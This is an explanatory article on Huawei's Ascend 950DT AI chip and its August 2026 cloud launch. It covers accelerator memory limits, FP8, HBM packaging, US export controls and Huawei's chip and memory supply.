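# Huawei's Ascend 950DT AI chip and its planned August 2026 launch on Huawei Cloud

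## What an AI chip does and what limits it

On 5 June 2026, Huawei said its next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, would reach its cloud service in August, ahead of the expected fourth-quarter launch, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Reports focused on the chip's native support for FP8, a family of formats that store each number in 8 bits. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026) lists this support along with wider memory bandwidth. Some reports also said the chip's design avoids the bottleneck in packaging high-bandwidth memory. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 cloud service opened to customers in China on 30 September and to customers abroad on 30 November.

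How much FP8 and memory packaging matter depends on where the time goes when an AI chip runs.

### Training, prefill and decode

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as in effect a bunch of matrix multiplications. The chip turns the input into a grid of numbers and multiplies it by much larger grids (the model's weights), layer after layer. Each multiplication consists of a huge number of small multiply-and-add steps, most of which do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once. The processor in an ordinary computer has to handle varied and complicated tasks. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that an accelerator gives up most of that versatility to do many more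 simple operations per second.

Training sets the model's weights. The chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in the output and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. Inference uses the finished model to compute answers, with the weights fixed. Training needs far more memory. For a model with 13 billion weights, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives rough training figures of 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the running averages that guide their adjustment and 2.5 TB for intermediate results, which operators have to spread over many chips. Inference with the same model needs one copy of the weights, 26 GB at two bytes each, and a cache that grows with the length of the conversation.

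That cache comes from the way language models produce text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, divides the work into two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, every further token takes another pass through the entire model, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the full conversation at each pass, the system stores intermediate results for every past token in a key-value cache, or KV cache. Each decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry to it.

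### Why fast arithmetic sits idle

Two rates set most of a chip's speed on this work. The arithmetic rate is the number of operations per second that the chip can perform, and the memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. They give two times for any job:

- arithmetic time = operations ÷ arithmetic rate
- memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

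A chip can usually fetch the next data while it works on the current data, so the total time is roughly the fetching time or the computing time, whichever is longer.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used American AI chip that first shipped in 2022, makes a convenient example. It performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 1 PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second), and its memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s. Suppose it runs LLaMA 2-13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 26 billion operations, and the weights fill 26 GB. The textbook's formulas then give these times, leaving the KV cache aside for the moment:

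| Job | Arithmetic time | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt | 53 ms | 7.8 ms |
| Decode, one token for one user | 0.026 ms | 7.8 ms |
| Decode, one token for each of 300 users | 7.9 ms | 7.8 ms |

In prefill, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for 2,000 tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode for one user, it fetches the same 26 GB of weights to produce a single token, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Making the arithmetic ten times faster would not speed up the answer. Training resembles prefill because it uses each weight for a very large batch of examples.

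As the last row of the table suggests, the usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that the chip uses each fetched weight in more calculations. On an H100 the two times are equal at about 300 users. But each user needs a separate KV cache, and the chip has to read all of the caches at every step. For LLaMA 2-13B, the cache of a single 8,192-token conversation takes 6.7 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for only about eight such conversations after the weights are loaded. Serving eight instead of one raises total output from roughly 100 tokens per second to only 340, mostly because reading the extra caches makes each step longer.

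LLaMA 2-13B is an unfavourable example, because its designers did little to keep the cache small. Newer models have smaller caches. In their review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) credit a technique in DeepSeek's models with shrinking the cache by roughly a factor of ten. Smaller caches leave room for more users, and in large enough batches arithmetic can become the limit for decode. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate prefill and decode chips, modelled decode chips with less arithmetic capacity than an H100 and found that they fell behind the H100 at a batch size of 256. Prefill shifts towards the memory limit when prompts are very short (64 tokens, say) or very long. "Arithmetic for prefill, bandwidth for decode" is therefore a good rule only for common settings.

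TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that the computing power of graphics processors has grown 60,000-fold over the past 20 years, while memory bandwidth has grown 100-fold. Engineers call this imbalance the memory wall. Huawei responded to it with two versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT, which has faster memory, for decode and training.

Storing each number in fewer bits helps with both limits. If the weights of LLaMA 2-13B take one byte each instead of two, they fill 13 GB, the H100 reads them in 3.9 ms, and more memory is left for caches. Many accelerators also perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A chip without 8-bit arithmetic can still store its weights in 8 bits and convert them to 16 just before use, which saves memory and reading time but does not speed up the arithmetic. Native support, meaning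 arithmetic units that work on 8-bit numbers directly, makes the arithmetic faster too, which should matter most in prefill and training.

Moving fewer bits also saves energy. Patel and Singh cite measurements on an older manufacturing process in which fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip took a few picojoules.

Eight-bit numbers are less precise because eight bits can represent only 256 different values. Patel and Singh report that in models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few intermediate values are often around a hundred times larger than the rest, and that simple conversion to 8-bit integers then badly damages the output. Much of the work on low-precision formats goes into handling such outliers.

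### What is inside the package

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package with several dies inside. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the main parts of a modern AI chip are the processor dies, or logic dies, which hold the arithmetic units, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, and large dies are also more likely to contain a defect, so designers put two or more processor dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight HBM stacks.

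An HBM stack consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, piled on a base die. Vertical copper-filled holes through the silicon carry power and data between the layers. HBM gets its bandwidth mostly from using many wires, each running at an unremarkable speed. In the HBM3E generation, more than 1,000 wires connect each stack to the processor, and each stack delivers about 1 TB/s. A circuit board cannot hold wires packed that densely, so the stacks and the processor dies sit together on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that contains little except fine copper wiring. The stacks also have to be right against the processor's edge, and generally only two of its four edges are free for them, which is one reason to build the memory upwards.

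Stacking memory dies is difficult. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes the problems that SK hynix, a Korean manufacturer and leading supplier of HBM, presented at an industry conference. The manufacturer has to etch the vertical holes and fill them with copper without contaminating the silicon, then grind the wafers thin. The finished dies are about 30 to 50 micrometres thick, so they warp and break easily. SK hynix had to roughly halve the thickness of the dies and the gaps between them to fit 16 layers into the height it had used for 12.

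Each added layer is also another chance for the stack to fail. The bonding machines have to place every die to within a few micrometres or better, and a small tilt in one layer can grow enough to ruin the stack several layers up. Patel and colleagues offer a simplified calculation in which each bond succeeds 99% of the time, so the chance of a good stack is 0.99 raised to the number of bonds. That chance is about 92% for eight memory dies on a base die and about 89% for twelve. Real yields fall faster because flaws too small to matter individually add up. Patel and colleagues think the greater losses come earlier, in making the dies, partly because power has to reach the top of the stack through the same vertical holes. Heat is a problem even in stacks that pass every test, because DRAM tolerates it poorly. They name HBM as the most common cause of failure in AI processors in large data centres.

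Joining the memory stacks to the processor is a separate step called advanced packaging. It puts mechanical and thermal stress on expensive parts, and one bad stack can ruin a package even if all its other dies work, so SK hynix tests its stacks before they leave the factory. A shortage of "HBM packaging" can mean either too few working stacks or too little capacity to mount them beside a processor. A chip design that makes mounting easier does not increase the supply of stacks.

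### Huawei, its suppliers and its cloud

Huawei was founded in 1987 and has about 213,000 employees, according to its own *Our Company*. It sells telecoms networks, phones and computing systems in more than 170 countries and regions. Ascend is its line of AI chips. The first, the Ascend 310, came out in 2018, and the larger Ascend 910 followed a year later. Huawei now calls the line the foundation of its AI computing strategy.

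Huawei designs these chips but relies on other companies for much of the manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to its customers' designs), produces the Ascend 950's processor dies. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, was the world's fourth-largest supplier of DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of the market, according to Yan's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). But no Chinese manufacturer was mass-producing HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM, in late November, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

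Huawei Cloud rents out computing power from Huawei's data centres. It accounted for 32.2 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion) of the 880.9 billion yuan in revenue that Huawei reported for 2025. Customers who rent do not have to buy, house or power the chips, or replace the ones that fail, and they can stop paying when the work is done. Some rent a group of chips and run their own software, which they have to adapt to Ascend. For customers who want only a model's output, Huawei Cloud opened an AI Token Service in September 2025, which runs models on its Ascend clusters.

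Renting also lets Huawei keep scarce chips and share them among many customers. After US sanctions cut off its supply of Ascend chips, the company could no longer sell systems built on the Ascend 910, but customers could still rent the chip through Huawei Cloud, as TechInsights noted in a review of it. A cloud launch is therefore fairly weak evidence of how many chips Huawei has been able to make.

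## 2019 to mid-2025: export controls and the shortage of memory

The sanctions that cut off Huawei's chip supply began before the company launched its first large AI processor. On 16 May 2019, the US government put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, a register of organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then needed a licence to send these companies most goods that US export rules cover, according to *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department.

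Huawei launched the Ascend 910 on 23 August 2019 and called it the world's most powerful AI processor (Huawei, 2019). It performed 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (Telecompaper, *Huawei launches Ascend 910 processor, MindSpore AI computing framework*, 2019), about a quarter of the rate of Nvidia's later H100. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, made the processor die. The package also held four HBM stacks (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). At the launch, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company had got used to the restrictions and did not expect relief from them (Fortune, 2019).

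TSMC went on making Ascend dies in Taiwan despite the listing. On 15 May 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended to Huawei its "foreign-produced direct product rule", which applies US controls to goods from other countries if the manufacturer used certain US technology, software or tools. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, after that month, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). In August the bureau widened the rule to cover any transaction in which a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. It also listed 38 more affiliates, over half of them Huawei Cloud companies. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September, Caixin Global (2020) reported.

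### Controls on chips, tools and memory

After targeting Huawei in 2019 and 2020, the bureau began in October 2022 to control types of product for China as a whole. The first such rule covered high-performance AI chips and the equipment essential for making advanced chips. It also covered some foreign-made products, so even Chinese companies that were not on any list could no longer freely have foreign foundries make advanced AI chips for them. Two more rules in October 2023 added equipment and adjusted the thresholds for chips. The bureau said it aimed to slow China's military modernisation.

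These rules both helped and hurt Huawei. They kept Nvidia's H100 out of China, which left Chinese AI companies looking for other chips. They also kept SMIC, the Chinese foundry that had to replace TSMC, from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC could still make 7-nanometre-class chips, roughly the generation of the first Ascend 910, because some older machines capable of making them remained available. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that the result was poor yields, especially for large dies.

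Yield, the share of dies that work, falls as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone-chip dies working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, about 18% of dies the size of those in Huawei's 2025 chip would work. The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's real yields may be quite different.

The rule that matters most for the Ascend 950DT came on 2 December 2024. It was part of a package that also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). For the first time the bureau controlled HBM itself. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions,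 and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), sets the limit by "memory bandwidth density":

- memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The bureau limited density rather than total bandwidth so that buyers could not get round the rule by using more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack then in production was over the limit. (SemiAnalysis describes the rule too narrowly, as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation.) The bureau would normally refuse licences for companies with headquarters in China. It said this was because China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM.

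The same rule covered machines that etch the vertical holes in stacked memory, which makes it harder for Chinese manufacturers to replace the imports. But it left openings, because exporters did not have to comply until 31 December and the HBM limit applied only to separate stacks. A stack already packaged with a processor came under the rules for the finished chip.

### The Ascend 910C

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. It went into mass production in the first quarter of that year and combines two processors from the previous model, the 910B, in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, and the package has 128 GB of memory.

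| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | about 0.8 PFLOPS | 0.99 PFLOPS |
| FP8 arithmetic | no native support | 1.98 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |

The 910C reaches about 80% of the H100's arithmetic rate on 16-bit numbers, and it has more memory and nearly the same memory bandwidth. The H100 doubles its arithmetic rate with FP8 but the 910C does not, so the 910C falls to about 40% of the H100's rate. This is a disadvantage in prefill and training but may not matter much in decode.

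Peak figures also leave out software, which was a serious weakness. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Much of the 910C came from abroad. The first public sign came in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI product and found a 910B processor made by TSMC. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC had by then cut off the customer through which the dies had apparently reached Huawei, and had shipped that customer nothing since 11 October. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

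A year later TechInsights examined several samples of the 910C and found that TSMC had made the processor dies and that the memory came from Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean producers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The memory was HBM2E, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*. Both companies said they had followed the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had ended all business with Huawei in 2020.

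Accounts differ on how old the TSMC dies were. According to GMX, TSMC said the wafers dated from before September 2020. Notebookcheck quotes TSMC as saying only that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one, which is consistent with production at any time up to the October 2024 cut-off. Lockwood, who maintains a public reference page on Ascend, says SMIC made the 910C's dies. Probably both foundries supplied them, as SemiAnalysis's production figures assume, and the samples TechInsights opened happened to contain TSMC's.

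### How much Huawei had stored up

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, gives the most detailed estimates of Huawei's stocks. It estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the controls. Tom's Hardware reported a lower estimate of two million. Each 910C needs two dies, so these would be enough for at most about 1.45 million and 1 million chips, respectively. Epoch AI identifies the go-between as Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company, and values the wafers bought in 2024 at roughly $500 million.

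Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 rule and its compliance date. Buyers had even more warning because Bloomberg had reported the plan in August. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the stacks on to Huawei.

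According to an analysis quoted by Tom's Hardware, this delay gave Huawei time to buy HBM legally. That seems doubtful. The rule for China as a whole was new, but the August 2020 rule already restricted foreign-made parts when a listed Huawei company was the end user, and SK Hynix evidently thought it had to stop selling to Huawei. A Chinese intermediary could perhaps buy HBM legally in 2024, but that doesn't mean it could legally pass it on to Huawei.

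Some HBM also arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-working chips that had working HBM attached, which would use the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. They think this trade stopped in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the volume from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

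### The forecast of a memory shortage

Patel and colleagues argued that it was out of date to focus on processor dies, as most discussion of Huawei's limits had until 2025. They expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, but thought SMIC would be able to replace them by then. They estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculated that at most 20,000 of those would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. They considered a widely reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips a year far too low, and forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs.

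Memory had no such replacement. Each 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips, and Patel and colleagues expected the foreign supply to run out by the end of 2025. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was producing ordinary DRAM in large amounts but had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made over 5 million with unlimited HBM. As further evidence, they cited trade talks in which China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

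The argument is persuasive on the direction of the shortage, though its authors were also campaigning for stricter controls, and several of the inputs are guesses. The date on which the stockpile would run out is especially uncertain. Epoch AI later started from the same 13 million stacks and found some left over:

| Step in Epoch AI's estimate | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
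| Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with a fifth lost in packaging | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After similar packaging losses, the remainder would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. But if Huawei's share was 60% instead of 80%, it would be enough for only about 20,000 more. Nobody outside the companies seems to know the true share.

The forecast held up well for 2025, for which Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips, but not for 2026. Patel and colleagues had said that Huawei would not reach even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million. Epoch AI thinks half of these chips do not use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower kinds of memory and dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models. Their estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support still looks about right, since Epoch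 AI's figure is 240,000, although those chips are a newer type with a different amount of memory. The supply of HBM therefore did limit production of the chips that needed it, and the forecast was wrong mainly because it assumed that nearly all useful Ascend chips would need it.

### CloudMatrix 384: joining weaker chips

Before it changed the memory, Huawei tried to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In March 2025 it launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which links up to 384 Ascend 910Cs to work as one machine. Huawei Cloud rents out a version called CloudMatrix 384, and that name is now commonly used for the whole system. The system fills 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between them. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, joins 72 much stronger chips in one rack.

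Lockwood lists the Huawei system at 300 PFLOPS and $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip with the network included. The 300 PFLOPS must refer to 16-bit arithmetic, since it matches 384 chips at 0.8 PFLOPS each. The system's combined memory bandwidth is about 1,230 TB/s, more than twice the 576 TB/s of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at 8 TB/s each.

The comparison is only fair if the chips can work together without waiting for one another. The design is fairly strong in this respect because all 384 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, but each sends only 0.4 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s in the Blackwell NVL72. A larger network also needs more switches and optical parts, which take up space, use power and sometimes fail. Patel and colleagues believe that even the switch chips came from TSMC, again through shell companies.

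Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the systems for customers by September 2025. If all of them were full-sized, they would account for about 115,000 910Cs, or nearly a fifth of the year's estimated output. Each full system also contains 3,072 HBM stacks, so making up for weak processors in this way used large amounts of the one component that Huawei could not yet get in quantity from a Chinese supplier.

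## September 2025: one processor with two kinds of memory

On 18 September 2025, Huawei announced that it had its own memory, ten days after SemiAnalysis forecast that a memory shortage would hold the company back. Rotating chairman Eric Xu presented three generations of Ascend chips in his keynote at the Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* calls this the company's first official long-range plan for these chips. The first generation, the Ascend 950, would come in two versions with the same processor die but different memory.

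Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the planned chips as follows:

| Chip | Planned date | FP8 arithmetic | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB of HiBL 1.0 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | fourth quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB, type not named | 9.6 TB/s |
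| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter of 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB, type not named | 14.4 TB/s |

HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 are Huawei's own types of memory, and Xu called both HBM. He described HiBL 1.0 as low-cost and more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E. The 950PR would use it for prefill and for recommendation systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. Xu said both jobs need a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The 950DT would use the faster HiZQ 2.0 for decode and training.

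Xu also said, as he had in a speech the year before, that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing processes for a relatively long time and had to build on the processes available to it. Huawei therefore could not count on much smaller transistors and had more reason to match the memory to the task.

Xu said all the new chips would have more memory and twice the bandwidth of their predecessors, but on the roadmap only the Ascend 960 does. The 950PR has the same 128 GB of memory as the Ascend 910C and half its bandwidth, and the 950DT has only a quarter more bandwidth than the 910C.

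### Why two memories make sense

To stay busy, a chip has to perform enough operations on each byte that it reads from memory. The number it needs is the ratio of its two main rates:

- operations needed per byte = arithmetic rate ÷ memory bandwidth

At 1 PFLOPS of FP8, the 950PR needs 10^15 ÷ (1.6 × 10^12), or 625 operations per byte. The 950DT reads memory faster and needs only 250. Nvidia's H100 needs about 590 in FP8, so the 950PR is balanced much like an H100. The 950DT has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed.

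Decode for a single user falls far below both numbers because each one-byte weight needs only one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per byte.

Suppose a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token, has 40 billion weights of one byte each. Reading them once means moving 40 GB.

| Job | Arithmetic time on either chip | Reading the weights, 950PR | Reading the weights, 950DT |
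|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt | 160 ms | 25 ms | 10 ms |
| Decode, one token for one user | 0.08 ms | 25 ms | 10 ms |
| Decode, one token for each of 300 users | 24 ms | 25 ms | 10 ms |

Both chips take about 160 ms to process the prompt. They can read the weights while they calculate, so the 950DT's extra bandwidth doesn't make this step faster. When generating the answer (decode) for a single user, the 950PR can produce at most 40 tokens per second and the 950DT at most 100. The older 910C, with 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth, could reach 80 if it stored each weight in one byte, so the 950PR is slower than the 910C at decode.

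On these figures, the 950PR is no faster than the 950DT at any job, but it costs less and Huawei could make it sooner. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives September 2026 prices of more than 80,000 yuan per card for the 950PR and more than 250,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, a customer who needs only prefill can buy three 950PRs for the price of one 950DT and get about three times the computing power.

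Even for decode, the 950DT provides less bandwidth per yuan than the 950PR. A 950PR at its full 1.6 TB/s gives 20 MB/s per yuan, and a 950DT gives 16. But the 950DT has more bandwidth on a single chip, so each user gets answers faster and a model has to be split across fewer chips.

### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the KV cache, the stored context of each conversation, which the chip must also read at every decode step. If 32 users each have a 1 GB cache, the chip reads 72 GB per step instead of 40 GB. A step then takes 45 ms on the 950PR and 18 ms on the 950DT. The 950DT is still 2.5 times as fast because memory bandwidth still limits both chips.

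Serving many users together narrows the gap. Each additional user adds 2 operations for every byte of weights, so counting only the weights, the 950DT reaches its arithmetic limit at 125 users and the 950PR at about 313. The two chips therefore have almost the same times in the last row of the table, 24 and 25 ms. But 300 caches of 1 GB would not fit into either chip, because the weights leave only 88 GB free on the 950PR and 104 GB on the 950DT. In practice, the chips would match only if the caches were much smaller or if a group of chips shared the weights, leaving more room for caches.

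Many large models use a mixture of experts instead of a dense design. Most of their weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 400 billion weights that uses 40 billion per token would read about 40 GB to write one token for one user, as in the example, but it would need several chips just to hold the weights. Batching helps it less than it helps a dense model, because different users' tokens go to different experts and each expert the chip reads serves only some users. If a token uses a tenth of the weights, it takes roughly ten times as many users to reach the arithmetic limit, or about 1,250 on the 950DT. Fast memory therefore remains useful at much larger batch sizes than for a dense model.

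Using separate chips for prefill and decode adds a delay, because the 950PR has to send the finished cache to the 950DT. Huawei gives the chips 2 TB/s of bandwidth for links to other chips, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction. At that rate, a 6.7 GB cache (the size of an 8,192-token conversation with LLaMA 2-13B) would take about 7 ms to send. This is short compared with the prefill itself, as long as the network isn't busy.

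The basic case for two memories holds despite these omissions, but they make the factor of 2.5 the most a customer should expect from the faster memory. The gain may be smaller in a well-filled system with small caches.

### Where the packaging claim came from

The claim that the Ascend 950DT avoids the HBM packaging bottleneck is harder to support. Its origin is unclear, but it does not seem to come from Huawei, and Xu did not make it in the keynote. He said Huawei's two memories would be "separately packaged with the Ascend 950 Die". He evidently meant that one memory goes into the 950PR and the other into the 950DT. The claim may have started with a hasty reader who thought the memory was packaged separately from the processor, though this is a guess. TrendForce's summary of the June 2026 announcement, which draws on the Chinese sites Mydrivers, Guancha and Eastmoney for its account of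 the chip, covers both memories but does not mention avoiding a packaging bottleneck.

The closest match in wording is a headline from six months after the announcement, 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), which the Chinese financial news site published on 5 December. The first half means roughly "Huawei's own HBM breaks through the packaging and testing bottleneck". The article cites research notes by financial institutions, which argue that the memory avoids the need for advanced lithography by using dense connections and a new structure. The institutions also expect makers of bonding machines and chip-packaging companies to gain business from it. Those companies would be unlikely to benefit if Huawei had found a way to do without difficult packaging, so the institutions seem to mean that Chinese industry is getting better at packaging.

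The design that 中财网 describes has a 4,096-bit interface, memory controllers inside the stack and five layers joined by "wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding". This technique joins whole wafers face to face, copper to copper, without the tiny solder bumps of ordinary HBM. Huawei plans to present a paper with the same features in its title at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), which relays Bloomberg. The 4,096-bit interface would be twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard.

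中财网 treats this design as the memory of the Ascend 950 series, but the paper's title doesn't mention a product, and the numbers fit the 950DT poorly. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's documentation shows four HBM stacks in the 950DT, so each stack in the 144 GB version must hold 36 GB. Current HBM3E dies hold 3 GB each, so five layers would hold at most 15 GB. Either Huawei's dies hold far more than usual, or the paper describes memory for another chip.

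### In what sense the claim could be true

Lapedus reports in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* that HBM and CoWoS are both in tight supply. CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") is TSMC's process for mounting processors and HBM stacks together on an interposer, and Nvidia uses it for its main AI chips.

The 950DT avoids the queue for CoWoS because, as Tom's Hardware points out, sanctions bar Huawei from TSMC's packaging lines. That would be true of any Ascend chip, and Huawei still has to have the memory joined to the processor elsewhere.

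Chinese companies may be able to mount the memory stacks. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength of the Chinese chip industry, since companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. JCET showed a packaging method for HBM3E at a trade fair in 2026, with a target of 960 GB/s per stack, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Four such stacks would give 3.84 TB/s, close to the 950DT's 4 TB/s. This suggests that mounting the stacks may be a smaller problem for Huawei than getting them, though it doesn't show that Huawei uses JCET's method.

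A design that really avoided advanced packaging would resemble SPHBM4, a standard that the industry body JEDEC has been preparing. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that SPHBM4 keeps the memory dies of HBM4 but puts them on a different base die, which has fewer connections and runs each of them faster. The stack can then sit on an ordinary organic substrate, the laminated board under most chips, even though such a board cannot hold wires as densely as silicon. This would remove the interposer under the memory, but a manufacturer would still have to produce the stacks.

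Huawei could have done something similar with HiZQ 2.0, but there is no public evidence that it did. At the time of the keynote, Huawei had not said how it made or packaged either memory, according to Tom's Hardware. A year later, it still had not said where or how they were made, according to a Reuters report cited by TrendForce.

### What the two memories probably are

The claim fits the 950PR much better than the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops. CXMT was already producing LPDDR in quantity by early 2026. LPDDR can sit further from the processor than HBM can, and it does not need an interposer. A purported picture of the 950PR shows two processor dies in the middle, with large modules above and below them. Epoch AI thinks the modules are memory and are too far from the dies to be HBM.

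The specifications support the same conclusion as the picture, whose origin is uncertain. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* summarises a Huawei white paper that lists a second version of the 950PR with 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s. Both figures are exactly seven-eighths of those for the full version. The simplest explanation is that the memory consists of eight equal parts, each with 16 GB and 0.2 TB/s, and that one part is missing or switched off in the smaller version. The HBM2E stacks in the older Ascend 910C also held 16 GB each but delivered 0.4 TB/s, so it would be odd for Huawei to develop a new kind of HBM with half that speed.

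A chip can reach 1.6 TB/s without HBM. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell has the same bandwidth with GDDR7, a type of memory made for graphics cards.

Huawei does call HiBL 1.0 an HBM, and Epoch AI says it may be a custom CXMT design somewhere between ordinary DRAM and HBM. A chip that depends on a single memory supplier has less need to follow an industry standard. Either way, the 950PR seems to have avoided the shortage of conventional HBM stacks, and probably the need for an interposer as well. The tradeoff is half the bandwidth of the 910C, which matters little for prefill.

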